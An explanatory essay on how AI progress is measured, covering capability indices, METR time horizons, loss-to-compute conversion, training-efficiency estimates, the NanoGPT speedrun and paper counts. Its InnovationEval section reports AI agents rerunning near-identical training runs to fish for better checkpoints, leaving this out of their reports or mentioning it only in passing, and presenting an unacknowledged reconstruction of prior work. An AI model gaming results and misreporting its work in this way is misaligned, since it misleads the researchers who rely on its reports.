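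A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress really is linear, the index is more likely than the time horizon to show a straight line, because it uses more data and more varied data. Varied data makes the ranking of models more reliable and less dependent on one kind of task, but it can't determine the spacing between their scores, which still comes from the assumed curve. A straight past trend also can't justify the scale if the scale is then used to test whether progress is speeding up.

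Epoch has since changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Error bars of this kind describe the uncertainty within a statistical model and do not cover the choice of the model itself. (Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, which features in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

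### How new benchmarks can bend the trend

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 27% to 73% in a year. If the benchmark's slope is 1, capability has risen by 2 units, but if the slope is 2, it has risen by only 1. An estimate of how fast models improve therefore depends on an estimate of the benchmarks' slopes. The fitting procedure can separate the two only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis doubts this assumption and notes that real benchmarks resemble the curve to varying degrees. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

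An index reduces capability to a single score, and what that score measures also depends on the mix of subjects in its benchmarks. If designers add many hard coding tests, a model that is especially good at coding will rise above the earlier trend, partly because the index now gives more weight to its strengths. Designers do add such tests, because a useful new benchmark has to separate the best current models. According to Lewis, the benchmarks published since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones.

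Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could quickly detect a sudden acceleration of AI research. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which suggests that noise may not be a serious obstacle. In real data, though, an analyst who sees the index start to rise faster would still have to work out whether the models or the benchmarks had changed.

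### How METR estimates the time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring difficulty in human time. The suite it used until late 2026 contained 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with answers that a computer can check. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (The average is geometric, which limits the influence of very slow attempts.) A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

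log(p/(1−p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here *t* is the human time and *p* is the model's chance of success. The time horizon *h* is the length at which *p* is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂ h = a/b, and the equation becomes:

p = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the ECI formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. The important difference is that difficulty here comes from timing people, whereas the ECI has to estimate it from the models' scores.

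For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. Its chance of success is 50% on two-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work alone. The systems usually finish much faster than humans do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who already knows the code could be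 much faster.

### Why steady scores become exponential horizons

METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and they are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length. Suppose that each doubling of length covers 6% of the tasks. A model that can complete everything up to a certain length then needs 6 more points to double its horizon:

h = h₀ × 2^(s/6)

In this equation *s* is the number of percentage points gained since the horizon was h₀. A steady gain of 12 points a year quadruples the horizon every year. Lewis finds roughly this relationship in METR's data, with the horizon doubling for every 6 points gained. A chart of raw scores over time looks much like METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis.

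The exponential doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because the time a task takes humans might have had little to do with how difficult it is for AI systems. The relationship is strong on METR's software tasks, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites weak relationships in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

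It is harder to settle what the exponential growth means. Lewis suggests that it has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. Data from human test-takers often fit a model of this kind. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's own code, though few people would say the engineers were ten times as able. If Lewis is right, an exponentially growing horizon corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability. But the data fit equally well if time is the right measure of capability, in which case steady gains in a test score reflect exponential gains in capability.

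### If capability were proportional to the horizon

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase was more progress than all AI research had made up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible for a minor upgrade. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade is worth about 40% of all previous progress. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, or about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

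The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the figure of about 12 hours literally. But better data would not remove the oddity, because it occurs with any quantity that more than doubles between two models, including training compute, where nobody considers it a problem. The example is a reason not to equate hours with capability, but it does not undermine the time horizon as a measure of task length. The distinction affects forecasts because some researchers use time horizons to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort.

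Taking logarithms does not guarantee equal steps either. In METR's equation, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow any rising curve shared by all 26 AI systems in their data. They estimated the curve from METR's 228 tasks and checked its predictions on families of tasks they had left out. Their best estimates were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 25-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

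Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they matched the two scales, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show general ability at the tasks, in the sense of item response theory, better than it shows the human time it is meant to measure.

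In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the change in trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulties.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times humans took to complete the tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. A bias that grows with task length would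 change the slope, for example if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for such a bias.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both indicators began to rise faster around 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test whether the change was real: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Because Epoch used the logarithm, steady exponential growth in the horizon counted as a constant pace.

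Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict later data poorly. Epoch also repeated the analysis with different ways of selecting AI models, in case more frequent releases had made progress look faster than it was.

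On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence.

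Lewis argues that the three measures may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, with a set of longer ones. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because a model must get many small steps right in a row to complete one. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on chains of ten rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would then make the score rise faster once models reached the longer tasks, and METR's trend does bend at about 25%, where the two sets meet. The ECI shifted from older benchmarks to steeper, reasoning-heavy ones at about the same time.

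An odd feature of METR's fit supports part of this account. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This could not happen if one slope fit short and long tasks equally well.

WeirdML fits both explanations. Epoch treats it as a skill that companies did not train for, whereas Lewis treats it as a single test whose slope did not change halfway through the period. Lewis calls the evidence for a shared artefact far from conclusive. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, where longer horizons require little extra ability, complicates the question further because models crossed it during the same years. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025.

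Epoch's tests are good evidence that the recorded trends accelerated. They can't show that capability itself did, because all eight curves take the vertical scale as given. A test with stable slopes and several years of results on either side of 2024 would be more informative, and WeirdML comes closest. Some real acceleration in mathematics and programming seems likely for now, because companies trained models heavily on those tasks, but the figure of two to three times is reliable only if the scales are.

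### METR's results of November 2026

After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

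The update also includes more open-ended tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such tasks is hard to measure on the same scale as progress in programming. Choosing a research direction, for instance, gives no quick signal of success that could be used to train or test a model.

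Kinniment and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, partly because the previous suite had too few tasks that the best models could not do. METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR saved some of this expense in its January suite by measuring human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimating the rest. Nguyen and Fithian add that the present relationship between human time and AI difficulty may not hold on longer tasks, so there may be another flat or steep stretch.

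Tests of this kind may also be a poor guide to ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For the leading models of September, an extrapolation from the ECI gives 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratio is over 100, though the comparison is loose because it relies on an assumed conversion from index points to hours, and some of the tasks employees give a model may be impossible. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. This is more damaging for forecasts than the gap itself, because a constant ratio would not have changed the growth rate. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

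### Anchoring the scale from outside

Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as one case of a general technique. A researcher estimates how difficult each task is for AI, finds how this difficulty relates to some outside quantity, which need not be time, and then expresses each model's ability in units of that quantity. The quality of the result depends on whether the tasks resemble real work and whether one number can describe each model's ability. It also depends on whether the outside quantity means the same thing for every task, whether it predicts success, and whether equal differences in it correspond to equal differences in difficulty. Human time meets most of these conditions for software, except between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative, but Naam's comparison casts doubt on this.

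The obvious alternative is to measure progress in money. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends data on AI use, estimates of economic impact, and willingness to pay. These figures arrive later and are harder to collect, but they are usually more meaningful. Prices are also on a ratio scale. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad, but notes that a customer's willingness to pay for an upgrade shows the upgrade's value rather than the gain in capability.

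Economic measures give conflicting results, however. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, but effects on employment have been difficult to find. While time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' output ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. The economic effect of a better model depends on customs, competition and how quickly firms reorganise.

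Lewis compares the situation with the early history of thermometers. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people wanted to measure, so these instruments had floors and ceilings too. The two liquids also expand slightly differently, so mercury and alcohol thermometers marked off in equal lengths disagree between their fixed points. Scientists had no correct thermometer to check them against. They improved their instruments and their theory of heat gradually, using each to improve the other, until thermodynamics defined equal intervals of temperature independently of any liquid.

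AI researchers start from a worse position than thermometer makers did. Most thermometers disagreed by small amounts, whereas one measure of AI progress rises linearly and another exponentially. Freezing and boiling water also gave everyone the same reference points, and AI has few equivalents because designers keep replacing benchmarks as models improve. In some respects, AI systems are easier to test than people, because they do not get tired and researchers can reset them or remove parts of them and test them again. Lewis thinks a theory could begin with the regular laws that connect a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it, and with effective compute, which multiplies physical computation by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

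## Loss, training efficiency and speedrun times

Some measures of AI progress don't use benchmark questions. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting text. Training efficiency depends on how many arithmetic operations a training run takes, and a speedrun is a race to train a small model in the fewest seconds. These measures have well-defined units, so building the scale doesn't require assuming an S-shaped curve. But lowering the loss by 0.01, or a speedrun record by a second, can still represent far more progress at one end of the scale than at the other.

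### Converting loss into computation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, and every drop of 0.01 multiplies the typical probability by about 1.01. Loss also has a true zero, where the model predicts each token with certainty, so it measures prediction error on a ratio scale.

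No model will reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. As training computation *C* grows, loss falls roughly according to a scaling law:

L = E + kC^(−α)

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation, and *k* and α are constants that researchers fit to their training runs. Only the excess *L* − *E* shrinks as *C* grows. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.063. At that value, each doubling of computation removes about 4% of the excess, and halving the excess takes about 16 doublings, or 60,000 times the computation.

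Suppose a new training method lowers the loss from L₁ to L₂ without using any more computation. Solving the scaling law for *C* shows how much more computation the old method would have needed to get the same result:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.05 and a new method lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.99. If *E* is 1.7, this is equivalent to using (0.30/0.29)^20, or about 2.0, times the computation. If *E* is 1.5, the ratio is (0.50/0.49)^20, or about 1.5. The same 0.01 drop starting from 3.00 is equivalent to only 1.17 times the computation when *E* is 1.7. A chart of falling loss therefore makes late progress look small next to early progress, and correcting it requires a value for *E*.

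Researchers can't observe *E* directly, so they estimate it together with α by extending a fitted curve to unlimited computation. A higher estimate of *E* usually comes with a higher estimate of α. The data determine the local slope, α(L − E), more precisely than either parameter. At a loss of 2.0, the slope is 0.015 both for E = 1.7 and α = 0.05 and for E = 1.5 and α = 0.03. With either pair, a drop of 0.01 in loss is equivalent to about doubling the computation. But reaching a loss of 1.8 would take 3.5 billion times the computation with the first pair and 25 million times with the second. The conversion is therefore fairly safe for a small improvement close to the fitted runs, but not for a forecast. It also can't be carried over to another collection of text, because *E* depends on the text and on how researchers divide it into tokens.

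### Estimating training efficiency

Converting loss into computation puts hardware and software progress in the same unit. The simplest way to measure training efficiency is to fix a target and track how much computation it takes to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. By 2019, researchers could match it with 1/44 of the computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. If hardware stayed fixed and efficiency kept doubling at that pace, halving a language model's excess loss would take about 21 years at the exponent of 0.063.

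Language models have no single target that researchers kept returning to, as they did with AlexNet, so the best-known estimate of progress is statistical. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a unit of computation achieves more in later years. Tadepalli quotes their central estimate, which is that reaching a fixed level of performance took half as much computation after every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The gain over the whole period was roughly 22,000 times.

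This method has a weakness: later models were also much larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's date on its performance from the effect of its size. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues later repeated the exercise using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss. Their estimates were higher than the earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. One likely reason for the higher estimates is that benchmark scores also reflect improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as training a model to reason, which a measure of text prediction mostly misses.

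### Gains that appear only at large scale

A more direct approach is to train models with and without a given innovation and compare them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and could not account for most of the 22,000-fold gain. In small models, most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, because the improvements partly overlapped. Innovations whose gains they estimated from other research added less than another factor of ten.

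Their explanation is that some innovations are worth more in larger training runs. They define the gain from an innovation as a function *f*(*C*), such that the new method with computation C/f(C) does as well as the old method with *C*. Suppose that the excess loss of the old method falls as k₁C^(−α₁) and that of the new one as k₂C^(−α₂). Setting the two equal gives:

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

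If the exponents are equal, the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so no single number describes it.

Gundlach and colleagues found equal exponents for most changes, but not for the switch from LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all models since. After subtracting an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. The size of the gain therefore depends on the loss at which the two are compared.

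The benefit of a second innovation, Chinchilla scaling, also depends on scale. Companies had followed a rule from 2020 that put most additional computation into larger models and too little into more training text. In 2022 researchers found a better balance. The two rules give nearly the same balance for small models, so the correction saves little computation there, but the difference grows with model size.

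Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the innovations together account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. (Tadepalli cites a larger total of 6,930, of which a factor of 2,700 depends on scale, leaving the same remainder.) The extrapolation is long, since the models had at most 29 million parameters and the fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts today's largest training runs above 10^26.

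If the finding holds, part of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas came from growth in computation. Suppose the exponents are 0.04 for the old method and 0.05 for the new one, so that the gain rises as C^0.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the measured gain of the new method over the old would rise by 33% a year even if nobody invented anything else, while progress measured against the new method would be zero.

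In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed, so growth in computation would no longer enlarge the gains from old inventions. The historical rate of progress could therefore overstate what researchers would achieve. But excluding all scale-dependent gains would understate it, because a laboratory that already has a great deal of computing power would immediately get the full benefit of a new invention like the Transformer.

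### How far apart the estimates are

There is less data on inference efficiency, and it usually comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency rose by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8).

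Raw prices fall much faster. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Tadepalli cites declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These figures include the effects of better chips, changes in profit margins, and savings that companies get from extra training, for instance by training a small model for longer or on a larger model's answers. Using ten times less computation per answer may require ten to a hundred times more computation in training, so it would be a mistake to count the saving as pure software progress.

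The table converts the main estimates into annual gains. Its second row comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months.

| Estimate | Kind of efficiency | Gain per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent changes only | Training | 1.09 times | 8 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training | 2.5 times | 9 months |
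| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference | 3.2 times | 7 months |
| Starting pace in the forecast by Chan and colleagues | Training | 6.3 times | 4.5 months |

The growth rate in the first row differs from the others by a factor of ten or more, and is best read as a lower bound because it leaves out the two inventions that mattered most. Tadepalli pools the first four rows, giving half the weight to the inference figure, and gets 2.5 times a year. The agreement between training and inference in the middle rows is encouraging but weak, because the inference estimate comes from a few models over a short period and varies strongly with the score chosen. The spread across rows carries over directly into estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort.

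### The NanoGPT speedrun

A competition with fixed rules removes many of these difficulties. The NanoGPT speedrun, created by Keller Jordan, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to a copy of the project's page at Ecosyste.ms, entrants must use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss is measured on text held back from training. Because the machine and the target stay the same, a shorter time should mean better software.

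The first speedrun entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. After nearly a hundred records, the time had fallen to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a run of 6.7 seconds.

Most records since January 2025 cut the time by less than 2%. Contestants adjusted how the model's layers connect, changed the size of the batches of text it learns from, or replaced the optimizer, the rule that updates the model after each batch. Two of the larger savings, about 8% each, came from using 8-bit numbers in place of more precise ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates that changes over one stretch of 2025 saved 28 seconds, 19 from machine-learning ideas and 9 from engineering, such as faster code for the chips or loading data in the background.

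Training time is the number of operations divided by the number the machine performs per second, so the record depends on both. Better engineering increases the operations per second but does not reduce the number needed, so it improves the record without improving training efficiency in the sense of the earlier estimates. A company with a fixed stock of computers would benefit from either faster operations or fewer of them. Some of the progress did not come from contestants. An upgrade of PyTorch, the software library they use, took more than four seconds off the record, and a change in the timing procedure added nearly four.

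The last two records differ from the rest. The first combined a new optimizer, more 8-bit arithmetic, a large table of short word sequences and several other changes, and cut the time by 41%. Brunborg then cut it by another 83%, mainly by using the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a passage from *Moby-Dick* or *The Merchant of Venice*, which a model this small would barely learn from seeing it a few times, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases in advertisements and birthday wishes.

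### Seconds, percentages and halvings

Saving 10 seconds from a 300-second run makes it about 3% shorter, and saving 10 seconds from a 100-second run makes it 10% shorter. In seconds, the two improvements are equal. But an idea that removes a tenth of the work would have saved 30 seconds in the first case, so counting seconds penalises ideas for arriving late. Taking the logarithm of the time solves this problem, because equal proportional cuts become equal steps. The history of the speedrun looks entirely different on the two scales:

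| Period | Record time (seconds) | Seconds saved | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 2,700 to 214.2 | 2,486 | 3.7 |
| January 2025 to the 39.9-second record | 214.2 to 39.9 | 174 | 2.4 |
| Record of 28 October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 | 33 | 2.6 |

Brunborg describes the latest record as a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. That is correct if improvement is measured in halvings of the speedrun time, but the record saved less than a fifth as many seconds as those others did, and about 1% of all the time saved since the contest began.

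The logarithm of the time is clearly the better measure, and it fits the growth models, which measure progress in doublings. But equal steps on the log scale still don't represent equal effort. A single lookup table reduced the log time by as much as about 75 earlier records combined, and a forecaster who drew a trend through the last three points would have found explosive growth in October 2026.

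### What the logarithm leaves out

Halving the speedrun time may not correspond to a halving anywhere else, because the contest takes place at one small scale. An innovation like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with computation, would show only a fraction of its eventual value there, while a trick that helps small models might seem much more valuable than it is. Lookup tables could be an example of such a trick, since a larger model that trains on far more text needs less help with common phrases. Chan and colleagues discuss both the concern that small experiments reveal little about what works at the frontier and the fact that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

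Contestants also tune everything to one target. One record came from ruling out impossible continuations of a token while measuring the loss, and another from adjusting a memory limit to the documents in FineWeb. The rules allow both changes, but neither is of much use to anyone training a different model. Even the loss of 3.28 may not mean the same thing across all records, because a model that reaches it by looking up familiar phrases has probably learned something different from one that reaches it without that help.

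Hardware also sets a floor on training time, because the chips need some minimum time to move data and exchange results, whatever the algorithm. If that floor is *F*, only *T* − *F* can shrink, and the logarithm of *T* will flatten as the record approaches *F* even if the ideas are as good as ever. If *F* is 5 seconds, for example, the latest record cut the removable time from 34.9 seconds to 1.7, a factor of about 20, while total time fell by a factor of about 6. The floor distorts log time in the same way that irreducible loss distorts loss, and it is just as hard to observe.

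### AI agents on the speedrun

The speedrun is a convenient test of whether AI can do AI research, because the runs are short and scored automatically. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 records into tasks in which an AI agent receives the previous record's code and has to reproduce the next improvement. The tasks can be given with or without hints, which range from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

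By 2026 AI agents were searching for improvements themselves. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect, compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. The runs used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, so that only the optimizer matters. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8%. However, Fable 5 ran for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for about one. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap.

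The choice of scale hardly affects this result, because the range of step counts is narrow. Fable 5 closed 80% of the gap when measured by the logarithm of the step count, instead of 82%. But the later savings took much more effort. The first day saved 280 steps, and the next 284 took more than a week.

Closing a gap to a known human record is also easier than setting one. In a separate experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at trying out optimizers, adjusting settings and combining existing methods, but had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Some failures had little to do with research ability. Claude Opus kept stopping when it was supposed to continue on its own, and OpenAI's Codex could spend hours on the same few settings. In June, Wang (2026) posted that an AI system from the company Recursive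 had reached 77.3 seconds on the main contest, against a record of 79.7, but the time does not appear in Brunborg's list of records.

*MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent must improve one component of a system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. Current agents are far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they are better at engineering-style tuning than at inventing methods. If this pattern holds generally, speedrun records will tend to exaggerate how much AI contributes to research as a whole, because speedruns reward tuning so heavily.

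### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests the harder skill of discovering a new machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently found. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong baseline.

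Neither came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of clock time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that some would look better by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Measuring progress by the agents' own reports would therefore have produced two successes. Checking such work takes researchers' time, which reduces any labour the agents save.

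Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best with a method based on an unacknowledged partial reconstruction of SDPO, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match SDPO's score even when it was given the text of the paper. So the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as generating them.

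InnovationEval compares the models with a single paper, chosen after it had succeeded. Most research projects fail, so 15% of SDPO's gains is not 15% of an average researcher's output. Owen and Bye also point out that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

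## Counting papers, citations and patents

A count of papers covers a whole field, whereas InnovationEval uses one paper as its yardstick. But the count gives every paper the same weight. Researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, have known since the 1920s how unequal scientific output is, and they have tried several ways of weighting it by value.

### Unequal authors and unequal papers

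In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers, a(n), falls roughly with the square of *n*:

a(n) = a(1)/n²

For every 100 authors with one paper, this law predicts 25 with two, about 11 with three and one with ten. If it held exactly, 61% of authors would have published just once.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that output is even more unequal. Under his rule, known as Price's square-root law, the number of authors who write half of a field's papers is the square root of the field's total number of authors. Ten authors would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors, and 100 would write half in a field of 10,000.

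Lotka's law implies less concentration than Price's law. In a field with 100 one-paper authors and nobody above ten papers, Lotka's law predicts about 155 authors, who together write 294 papers. Price's law would credit half of those papers to the 12 most productive authors, because the square root of 155 is about 12. Under Lotka's law, those 12 write only 82 papers, or 28%, and it takes the top 32 to reach half. Most real literatures also seem to be less concentrated than Price's law implies.

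Citations are even more unequal. In 1998 the physicist Sidney Redner examined 783,339 papers published in 1981. About 47% had never been cited and 81% had fewer than ten citations, while 64 papers had more than 1,000. Among highly cited papers, the number with at least *x* citations fell roughly as 1/x². This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution.

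In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price derives such distributions from a process in which success makes further success more likely. A paper that many people have already cited is easier to find, so it attracts more citations. If that is how the tail arises, citations probably exaggerate the differences in value between papers.

### When a doubled count adds little

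If a field publishes twice as many papers with the same mix of quality, their expected total value also doubles, so heavy tails alone do not make paper counts misleading. The count grows faster than total value when the additional papers are worse on average than the existing ones.

The distribution of citations suggests how large this effect could be. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano found in 2008 that in many fields, citations divided by the average for the field and year follow a similar bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With the spread they estimated, the top tenth of cited papers receives about 44% of the citations and the bottom half about 13%. If value is proportional to citations, a field that doubles its number of papers by adding ones that resemble its bottom half increases their total value by only about 25%.

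The count can also overstate progress when only the best result matters. A company that needs one training method will adopt the best available. If the value of results has the same tail as the citation counts Redner studied, doubling the number of papers raises the typical value of the best one by only about 41%, even if average quality stays the same.

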